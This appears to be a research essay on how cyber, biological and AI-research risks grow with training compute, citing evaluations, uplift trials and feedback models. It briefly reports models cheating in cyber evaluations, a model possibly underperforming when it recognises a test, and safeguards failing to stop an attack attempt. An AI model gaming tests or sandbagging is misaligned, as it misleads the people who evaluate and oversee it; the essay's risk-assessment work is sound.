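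Shorter tests also suggest that cyber ability has been growing faster relative to training compute. AISI estimates the length of cyber task that models can complete 80% of the time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that to every 4.7 months. With training compute growing fivefold a year, that is about 2.1 and 3.7 doublings per tenfold increase in compute. These are successive estimates of a trend, not measurements of two separate periods, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded both estimated trends.

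How far a model gets also depends on its token budget. No tested model solved The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined five models on the range and found that three were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off early in the attack, and the newer Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high average, short of full completion. With the three that were still improving, an attacker could get further by spending more on each run, without anyone training a larger model.

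The simulated network is easier to attack than many real ones. It has no active defenders, models are not penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a path to the data. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has gained access, but is uncertain whether it would succeed against well-defended systems. AISI has also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which could inflate some scores.

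### Turning completion rates into expected harm

To get from test results to harm, Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm per year for ten kinds of attack, from phishing to disrupting critical infrastructure. They multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success. The harm AI adds is the total with AI minus the total without it.

An attack has several stages, such as getting into a network and taking the data. If all of them must succeed, the chance P that an attempt succeeds is

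P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ,

where each p is the chance of completing one stage, given that the earlier stages succeeded. This is the formula for multi-step tasks again, except that each stage has its own probability. A model that improves several stages at once raises P by more than it raises any of them. In one of Anterola and colleagues' examples, raising one stage from 50% to 80% and another from 70% to 95% more than doubles the chance of success, from about 5% to about 12%.

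An attacker sometimes has several possible routes and needs only one to work. If two independent routes have success probabilities p₁ and p₂, an attacker who tries both gets through with probability 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). When each route works 30% of the time, that probability is 51%. Improving one route to 60% raises it to 72%, a gain of 21 points instead of the 30 it would be if that were the only route. Alternative routes make attacks more likely to succeed at every level of ability, but they reduce the gain from improving any single route.

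The calculation starts from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divide this sum among the ten kinds of attack. They then make an assumption about how much harm a publicly available model as capable as Mythos Preview would add to each.

For example, the estimate for ransomware attacks on large companies assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 10% more with it. It also assumes that 60% of the extra attempts succeed, which is the newer Mythos Preview's completion rate on The Last Ones, and that each success does $4 million of harm. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

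Expected harm from all ten kinds of attack totals $67.9 billion a year. The total would be $55.9 billion with a completion rate of 20%, and $49.9 billion with a rate of zero. Anterola and colleagues assume that harm rises linearly with the completion rate, so every ten percentage points add $3 billion. If that is roughly right, any unevenness in the harm from equal compute multiples must come from the earlier steps linking compute to the completion rate.

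The total is high even for a model that never finishes the simulated attack, because about $49.7 billion of it comes from phishing, common malware and other attacks by less skilled criminals. Anterola and colleagues keep that part fixed when they vary the completion rate, although a weaker model would presumably be less useful for those attacks too. The calculation therefore probably understates how much harm grows with ability.

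Anterola and colleagues repeatedly stress that most of their inputs are assumptions. They chose the values for the ten kinds of attack so that the baseline would total $500 billion. Their stage probabilities for the ransomware attack multiply to 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% they use for the same attack, and they leave the discrepancy unresolved. They also apply the higher success rates only to the extra attempts. If existing attackers reached the same rates in the six kinds of attack where AI has the advantage, the total would rise by another $96.5 billion on the same inputs.

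Harm also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a public API (an interface that lets anyone use a model running on the developer's servers).

| Release condition | Exposure factor (assumed) | Added harm per year (modelled) |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
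| Public API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Developer's own use only | about 0 | less than $0.01 billion |

The ranges reflect different kinds of attacker, since a state can pose as a legitimate customer more easily than a petty criminal can. On these figures, opening a vetted-access model to the public increases the added harm about 200-fold, while raising the completion rate from zero to 60% increases it by 36%. No measurements support the exposure factors, so the 200-fold figure could be far too high or too low. But even with a much smaller difference, two models with the same training compute could carry very different risks.

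Anterola and colleagues' one strong claim is that public access to a model at Mythos Preview's level would add more than $1 billion of expected harm a year, even if cybercrime now costs only $100 billion. They take the $1 billion figure from California's SB 53, an AI safety law that applies it to a single incident, and use it only as a rough reference. By the same calculation, public access to a model that never completes The Last Ones would also add more than $1 billion a year, so the claim doesn't show where a capability threshold lies.

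They propose that developers strengthen safeguards once a model's completion rate on The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of a confidence interval lies above zero. This requirement is meant to prevent one lucky run from triggering the rule, but it doesn't, because a single success always puts the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose above zero. The rule can also miss a capable model. One that truly succeeds 20% of the time would fail every run in about one in nine sets of ten runs.

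### Expert estimates for nine scenarios

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, relied more on outside experts. Their study, led by SaferAI, covers nine scenarios with different attackers and targets. They split expected harm into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success, and the damage per success.

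For each scenario, Murray and colleagues first estimated the harm without AI from threat reports and past cases. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Language models simulating experts produced estimates on a larger scale, and one human expert checked these for implausible values. A simulation then combined the estimates and their uncertainty.

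In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of the time raised the estimated harm above the level without AI. A model that could reliably solve every benchmark task would raise it significantly further. Murray and colleagues found that AI did not consistently help either low-skill or high-skill attackers more, and that none of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios.

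Because the factors multiply, harm can accelerate even when each of them grows steadily. If AI raised all four by 20% (an invented figure), harm would roughly double, and a second 20% rise would add about twice as much harm as the first. If AI affected only the chance of success, harm would grow more slowly, and only until that chance reached 100%. A single curve for cyber risk is therefore an average of differently shaped curves for different scenarios.

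The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about probabilities. Their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. The simulated experts predicted less total risk than the human ones, and that gap also widened with difficulty. The estimates are therefore least certain for the most capable models. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. Anterola and colleagues report that the best models now score about 93% on Cybench, one of the two benchmarks, so it has lost much of its use.

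### What steepens or flattens the curve

A model can enlarge the pool of attackers by doing work that used to require an expert. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a comparison of AI agents with humans in offensive cyber operations. The pool could grow abruptly, because a model that needs an expert's help at one step is useful only to people who have an expert, and a small improvement at that step can make the model useful to everyone else. Anterola and colleagues add that once models run whole attacks themselves, the number of attempts may depend on the models' capability rather than on the number of criminals.

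Attempts are already cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. At $85 a run, a completed attack would cost $850 with a model that succeeds one time in ten and $142 with one that succeeds six times in ten, both small sums for 20 hours of expert work.

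With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 10% to 65% as the success rate per attempt goes from 1% to 10%, and from 65% to nearly 100% as the rate goes from 10% to 60%. When repeated attempts are inexpensive, risk therefore rises most steeply while models still fail most of the time, which leaves less room for it to rise later. A defender who notices the first failed attempt and shuts the attacker out would remove much of this effect.

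How fast organisations patch (install fixes for known flaws) also changes the shape of the curve. Suppose a company installs a fix 30 days after a flaw becomes public. An attacker who needs 40 days to write working attack code is too late. If better models cut this to 20, 10 and then 5 days, the company is exposed for 10, 20 and then 25 days. The first two halvings each add 10 days of exposure, and the third adds 5. A company that patches after 10 days would be exposed only after the third halving, for 5 days.

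Models have not improved equally at finding flaws and at exploiting them. Anterola and colleagues report that Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend at exploitation but found its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget less clear. Better exploitation mainly endangers organisations that are slow to fix publicly known flaws, whereas better discovery would also endanger those that patch at once, because no fix exists for a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

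Exploitation also has an all-or-nothing step, which is running code of the attacker's choice. ExploitBench, a public benchmark, gives models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how far they get towards that step. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% but never reached it. The most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

Defenders can use the same models. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several frontier models to search a test copy of their own research platform for configuration errors, and found and fixed several real ones. Anterola and colleagues leave such benefits out of their main estimate. If defensive AI cancelled half the added harm from less skilled attackers, their total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. A constant offset like this lowers the curve, but the curve still rises. To keep it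 flat, defence would have to improve as fast as offence. That depends partly on whether defenders get new models first and how quickly they act on what they find.

Restricted access can give defenders that head start, but it may not last long. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards. Kimi K3, whose developer planned to publish its weights in July 2026, completed The Last Ones about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

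The harm from one multiple of compute can therefore arrive in two parts, first when a company gives selected users a new model and again when another developer releases a comparable one openly. Anterola and colleagues assume exposure factors under which open weights do over 400 times as much harm as vetted access. The open release can happen without further growth at the frontier. A ceiling on the largest training runs would not slow developers who are still below it, so it could shorten the time defenders have between the two releases.

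## Biology: high test scores and uncertain practical help

Researchers assess the biological risk from AI models by testing what the models know and by running trials to measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a model's help than without it. They have no equivalent of the simulated networks that evaluators use for cyberattacks, because much of the work in biology is physical and a realistic test would be too dangerous to run. Models now beat experts on some knowledge tests, but trials in real laboratories have found much smaller effects than those scores suggest.

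### Why the hardest stage matters

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages and multiply the chances of success at each, as they do for cyberattacks. Some stages mostly require information, which a language model can supply. Others require physical access or tacit knowledge, which is skill people learn by practice and find hard to put into words.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there are only two stages. Someone has a 30% chance of getting the science right and a 1% chance of managing the practical work, so their overall chance is 0.3%. A model that raises the science chance to 90% triples the overall chance, but only to 0.9%, a gain of 0.6 percentage points. If the practical chance later rose to 50%, a much smaller improvement in the science, from 80% to 90%, would add 5 percentage points, about eight times as much.

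Large gains in knowledge may therefore add little risk while practical barriers hold, and a modest gain may add a lot once those barriers are overcome. As with cyberattacks, the barriers protect less if a stage can be completed in several interchangeable ways. Tripling a small chance of success still matters if a single success could kill a great many people.

In a small example of how requirements combine, one of Anthropic's tests asks models for a design that meets two requirements at once. In the results published with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, every model could meet one or the other, but none could meet both.

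The idea that risk as a whole behaves this way is still a hypothesis. Researchers could test it with a harmless laboratory trial that gives half the participants a model, and gives half of each group practical help, such as an experienced technician. If the hypothesis is right, the model should make much more difference to people who have that help. If the trial is repeated with successive models, completion rates should stay low at first as knowledge scores rise, then climb quickly. Completion rates that rose steadily with the scores would be evidence against the hypothesis. The trials published so far compare people with and without a model, but they don't vary practical help this way.

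### Models outscore virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, consists of questions about problems that come up in virology laboratories, many of them with images. In the hardest version, a model must select every correct answer and no incorrect one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions within their own areas of expertise, while the best model in the original study scored 43.8%.

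| Test-taker | Date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 2025 | 22.1% |
| Best model in the original study | 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 47.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | about 52% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57.4% |

The scores for the three Opus models come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The GPT-5.5 score comes from Anterola and colleagues, and the Mythos Preview score comes from *Section 2*, an online summary of that model's card. The score rose by about 15 points between Opus 4.1 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic has not disclosed its training compute, but if it grew at the average rate for frontier models, it roughly tripled over the same period.

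A high score shows that a model can answer an expert's question, but a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. On work done entirely at a computer, however, models seem to help novices a lot. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 study of eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks in which novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

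### Novices in the laboratory

The largest laboratory trial found much less. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use frontier models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that stand in for the laboratory work of producing a virus. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

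Four people with models finished (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models seriously hindering people or raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%. Far fewer people finished than the researchers had planned for, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

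The participants with models did get further. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more participants succeeded with models than without. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

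Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, advise researchers to decide in advance how much uplift would be dangerous and then test whether they can rule it out, instead of reporting "no significant difference". They give fivefold uplift as an example of a dangerous level. Hong and colleagues' results make fivefold uplift on tasks like these unlikely, but leave a doubling quite possible.

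An uplift ratio also can't be turned into an amount of risk without knowing the chance of success without the model. A doubling could mean a rise from one in a million to two in a million, or from 20% to 40%. If nobody succeeds without a model, a single success with one makes the uplift infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people a new capability.

Part of the difficulty was getting good answers from the models. The models often suggested the wrong materials for the task that needed the most analysis, and people who used them more did no better at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

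The trial could overstate or understate what people can do with a model's help in a real project. The researchers provided a working laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project, so real projects would be harder. But models have improved since mid-2025, and people are getting better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

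Participants could use Claude Opus 4. As a precaution, Anthropic had already treated this model as crossing its lower biological threshold, which concerns help with known weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had done so. The threshold therefore took effect without anyone having shown that the model helped novices finish practical work.

A smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), found a larger difference, but with only ten people. Employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a lead at least that large about one time in four. After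 a second attempt, four of the five with the model had succeeded. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the internet-only group, implying that either two or three of the five had succeeded by then. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the result harder to interpret.

In an earlier version of the study, volunteers used a model with vision and speech, whose instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. A better model or interface could fix a fault like this, which would remove a practical barrier without anyone becoming more skilled.

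### Experts writing plans

Anthropic's own trials instead test whether a model helps people with PhD-level expertise write a detailed protocol for a difficult virology task. Participants don't carry out the protocol. Graders score it and count up to 18 critical errors, any one of which would probably make the protocol fail.

| Model | Time allowed | Average score with model | Uplift | Critical errors |
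|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | – | 0.40 | 1.32 times | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 1.82 times | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 or 0.67 | 1.97 times | 5.6 or 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | – | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | up to 0.68 | – | 4.3 |

Opus 4.5 has two sets of figures because Anthropic's November 2025 and February 2026 cards differ. Uplift is each group's score divided by the score of a control group that had only the internet. This ratio rose only slightly from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, but the Opus 4.5 control group also had more time and did better. Dividing the scores by the uplift gives control scores of about 0.27 for Opus 4 and 0.34 for Opus 4.5, so the gain from using the model rose more steeply when measured as a difference, from 0.22 to 0.33 points.

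Anthropic reported in February 2026 that participants with Opus 4.6 scored lower and made more critical errors than those with Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 group had one day less to work. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, and that a model which recognises a test may underperform on it. The lower scores are therefore weak evidence that progress had stopped. The earlier rise to 1.97 is also weak evidence that uplift was about to exceed 2.

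Other tests of the same two models gave mixed results. Opus 4.6 passed the lower threshold on all six of Anthropic's computational biology tasks, compared with three for Opus 4.5, but its VCT score barely changed. In a trial with 20 molecular biology PhDs, participants with either model scored about twice as high as the control group, with no significant difference between the models. But experts judged none of the plans both highly creative and likely to succeed.

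Anthropic originally said that an uplift above two, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors, would be an important sign of growing capability. In February 2026 it lowered the error figure to 1.8, arguing that this better reflected the obstacles to carrying out a complex protocol. Two months later, the Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 errors, which would have met the original criterion but not the new one. The stricter figure is reasonable because one critical error can ruin a plan, but the change made it harder to track how close models were getting to a threshold.

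Chan and colleagues report that, in earlier trials, OpenAI found at most a mild, statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4 among 100 participants, and the research organisation RAND found no significant difference in viability between attack plans written with and without a language model. The newer results suggest that models have since become more useful for planning, but the trials are hard to compare because their tasks and participants differed. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes another Anthropic trial, on acquiring biological weapons, with groups of eight to ten people. It lists no such trial for the six other developers it covers.

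### Why biology has no numerical threshold

Anterola and colleagues quantify cyber risk but decline to quantify biological risk, because nobody can observe the attempts, the chance of success or the harm per success well enough. The base rate of sophisticated biological attacks is effectively zero, and the harm from a successful one is hypothetical. Experts can estimate the missing numbers, but there is no record of past attacks to check their estimates against.

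Biology also lacks a suitable test. Anterola and colleagues found none that leaves models room to improve, has support from outside the company that uses it, and covers the whole process.

| Measure | Room to improve? | Independently validated? | Covers the whole process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | No | Yes | No |
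| Anthropic's expert trials | Yes | No | Nearly, but only on paper |

They do describe what a threshold might look like once better evidence exists. Experts would estimate a model's effect at each stage, with their uncertainty, and a simulation would combine the estimates. Safeguards would tighten if the model raised the overall chance of success by more than a preset factor, such as two, and most of the gain came at the practical stages. A high VCT score would not be enough. Models have scored above the expert average for some time, so a rule based on that alone would already have taken effect.

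Without such a threshold, developers have to rely on judgement, and sometimes on comparison with other models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the biological risk of Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection, as "Limited", partly on the grounds that it does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. If each new model were only slightly more helpful than the last, a long series of models could all pass this comparison while the level of risk rose.

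### Novices and experts may face different curves

Novices may lack both knowledge and practical skill, so a model that supplies only knowledge leaves them without the skill, which is harder to acquire. People who already have the skill can use better information immediately. Chan and colleagues expect people with some university training in biology to gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists would mostly gain speed and breadth. State programmes might gain least in relative terms, but a small improvement could matter more there because they have staff, equipment and data.

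Novices and experts also affect expected harm differently. There are far more novices than experts, so a model that made many novices capable could sharply increase the number of serious attempts, though an expert might attempt something much more harmful. Anthropic's two biological thresholds roughly follow this division. The lower one covers help with known weapons for people with basic technical backgrounds, and the upper one covers help with far more destructive weapons for capable teams.

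Uncertainty has grown over whether models cross the upper threshold. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next version, urged Anthropic to develop new expert-level tests, run larger human trials and commission independent risk assessments.

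As in cyber offence, the risk also depends on how a developer releases a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable, the generally available form, has extra safeguards that block certain biological tasks.

### What the next multiple of compute might add

The evidence is consistent with at least three curves relating training compute to risk. If the risk from novices is flat, the next multiple of compute adds almost no risk, and slowing compute growth would do little for biological safety. Hong and colleagues' main result fits this curve, but it also fits one that starts flat and later rises, and a trial with mid-2025 models can't distinguish between the two.

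For experts, the improvement looks more gradual. Critical errors fell from 9.6 to 4.3 over five models, with one reversal. If risk tracks the average quality of a plan, each equal multiple of training compute might add a similar amount of risk, as a constant growth allowance assumes.

But if one critical error ruins a plan, the same steady progress raises the chance of an error-free plan slowly at first and then quickly. If, for illustration, all 18 possible errors were equally likely and independent, an average of 8.4 errors, as with Opus 4, would leave about a 0.001% chance of a plan with none. At Mythos Preview's 4.3, the chance would be 0.7%. Halving the average again would raise it to 10%, and another halving to 33%. Real errors tend to cluster, so error-free plans would probably appear sooner than this, though someone would still have to carry them out. The calculation doesn't estimate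 the actual chance of an attack, but it shows that the small effect of the first halving is little reassurance about later ones.

Practical barriers may also weaken. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading models matched or exceeded experts on tasks that combined biology with software, and an OpenAI model wrote and ran a procedure on a laboratory robot. *LabApprentice* (2026) went further, with Claude Opus 5.5 writing and running programs for robots and instruments while researchers operated the bench. Planning good experiments remains difficult for models. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which uses simulations of real laboratories, the best model averaged below 50 out of 100. Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was accepting an explanation without a test that could rule out the alternatives.

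The distance between the three curves depends partly on factors that training compute does not measure, such as how cheap and widespread laboratory automation becomes and how well suppliers screen orders. In the two-stage example, raising the knowledge stage from 80% to 90% adds 0.1 percentage points to the overall chance of success when the practical chance is 1%, and 5 points when it is 50%. If the practical chance rose that much over a few years, the same multiple of compute could add fifty times as much risk, even if it improved the model by the same amount. Strong physical controls would keep the added risk small even as models improved.

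## Automated AI research: when the same compute buys faster progress

Automated AI research can make the next model arrive sooner, whereas crossing a capability threshold in cyber offence or biology can let a model do more harm but doesn't speed up its successor. AI companies already use their models to write code, run experiments and look for better algorithms. If the models become good enough at this work, algorithms will improve faster, and each later unit of training compute will produce more capability than the same amount did before.

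Faster progress would also worsen the other risks. Anterola and colleagues warn that defences may not keep up with threats from newer models, and that people may understand those models less well, which would make it easier to lose control of them. They don't try to calculate expected harm, because nothing like this has happened before.

### Adding AI labour to the equation

In the main version of their model, Whitfill and colleagues treat experimental compute, E, as the only input to better algorithms. In an appendix, they add research labour, L. If A is again the multiplier from better algorithms, then

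dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ.

The new exponent, α, sets how much labour matters relative to experiments. At 0 only experiments count, and at 1 only labour does. As before, λ sets how much extra research input helps, and β how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of algorithms:

g_A ∝ (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ / A^β.

The numerator is research effort, and the denominator grows as the easier ideas run out. So algorithms can improve by a steady percentage each year only if research effort keeps growing. For OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues cite estimates of about 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year.

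Now suppose that AI systems do all the research labour. The amount of labour depends on how many chips run these systems and how much research each chip produces. Better algorithms increase the second quantity, so let

L = K × A^φ,

where K is the number of chips. If φ is 1, algorithms that are twice as efficient let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If each researcher also becomes more skilled, φ is higher.

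To see whether progress can sustain itself without more compute, hold E and K fixed and put this expression for L into the growth rate:

g_A ∝ A^(αλφ − β).

Everything now depends on the sign of the exponent. If αλφ is greater than β, each improvement in algorithms adds more research effort than it takes to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The growth rate then rises with every improvement. If αλφ is smaller than β, algorithms still improve, but more and more slowly. Dividing by β turns the condition for self-sustaining acceleration into

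φ × α × (λ/β) > 1.

With the OpenAI estimates, α × (λ/β) is about 0.64, so φ would have to exceed about 1.6. Running more copies of equally skilled researchers would not reach that threshold, but more copies of better ones might.

The table shows how long each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would take with a fixed amount of compute. It uses the OpenAI estimates and assumes, for illustration, that β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

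| Doubling of algorithmic efficiency | Months needed if φ = 1 | Months needed if φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| Third | 9.9 | 4.1 |
| Fourth | 12.8 | 3.4 |
| Fifth | 16.4 | 2.8 |

Five doublings take about 53 months in one case and 21 in the other. If φ is 2, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 35 months, so it must stop holding at some point. The estimates of α and λ/β also come from one company whose researchers were human, so we can't use them to determine which column is more accurate.

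### How scarce experiments slow the feedback

Researchers have to test their ideas, and large experiments need a lot of compute. The equation may understate this constraint. In it, ten times the labour always multiplies research input by the same factor (4.7 if α is 0.67), however little compute is available for experiments.

Extra labour might soon stop helping. A company might have enough compute for 100 experiments a month and staff who come up with 50 worth running. If AI triples the number of ideas to 150, the company can run 100 experiments instead of 50. If AI triples it again to 450, the company can still run only 100, so it gains only if AI also chooses better experiments or reduces the compute each one needs.

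Even feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can raise the pace a great deal while compute grows. Suppose experimental compute and the chips running AI researchers both grow at rate g. For algorithms to improve at a steady rate, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast:

β × g_A = λ × (g + αφ × g_A).

Solving for g_A gives

g_A = (λ/β) × g / (1 − φ × α × λ/β),

which holds only when the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. With φ at 1 and all compute growing at 0.2 OOMs a year, algorithms would improve by about 0.52 OOMs a year. If human staff did the work instead and their numbers grew 1.6-fold a year, the figure would be 0.19. AI labour would nearly triple the pace without setting off runaway growth.

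More compute would also speed up any runaway growth, often called an intelligence explosion. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought, cites an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At 0.2 OOMs a year, a tenfold increase takes five years. Forethought adds that a shortage of compute might prevent an intelligence explosion altogether. If so, a constant growth allowance would gradually ease that shortage and could make one possible.

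### The same allowance after a fivefold speed-up

Whitfill and colleagues estimate from their data on time horizons that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, or 0.54 orders of magnitude (OOMs). If a rule lets physical compute grow by 0.2 OOMs a year, effective compute grows by 0.74. If AI made algorithmic progress five times faster under the same rule, effective compute would grow by about 2.9 OOMs a year.

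| | Before the speed-up | After a fivefold speed-up (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in physical compute | 0.2 OOMs a year | 0.2 OOMs a year |
| Growth from better algorithms | 0.54 OOMs a year | 2.7 OOMs a year |
| Growth in effective compute | 0.74 OOMs a year | 2.9 OOMs a year |
| Yearly multiple of effective compute | 5.5 | about 830 |
| Time for effective compute to grow tenfold | 16 months | 4 months |

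In the time it takes physical compute to grow by one order of magnitude, effective compute grows by 3.7 orders of magnitude before the speed-up and 14.6 after it. Even if risk rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, which is the most favourable case for a constant allowance, the same multiple of physical compute would come with about four times as much added risk as before.

A regulator could not easily make up the difference by tightening the limit on physical compute. Physical compute would have to shrink by about 99% a year to bring the total back to 0.74 OOMs a year. Freezing physical compute would directly remove only 0.2 of the 2.9 OOMs a year, although a freeze that also covered experiments would slow algorithmic progress too.

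The starting figure of 3.5-fold a year is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about twofold to 37-fold. That range would put the total after the speed-up between 1.6 and 8 OOMs a year. Whitfill and colleagues also measured the figure while compute was growing much faster than 0.2 OOMs a year. If a cap covered experimental compute as well as training runs, algorithms would probably start out improving more slowly.

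### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The two companies with the most detailed public evidence seem to be in different positions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though it found that AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved.

A month later, by contrast, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, in an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Recursive self-improvement here covers AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors.

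The interview doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. AI can do a growing share of the research while progress stays on trend, because new ideas get harder to find and research effort has to keep growing to maintain the same pace. AI's contribution may also have grown between the two statements. The October report is stronger evidence about the speed of progress, since Kavukcuoglu's remark includes no measurement.

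METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a clear acceleration after eleven weeks of work with access to internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined records of training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR also studied scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimated that they had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

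Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may differ on more complex work.

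METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Doubling the overall pace of progress would imply a much larger speed-up in research labour. Anthropic gives an example in which compute and algorithms each contribute a threefold gain a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would mean an 81-fold gain a year. If compute still contributed only threefold, algorithms would have to contribute 27-fold, which is three times their previous pace on a logarithmic scale.

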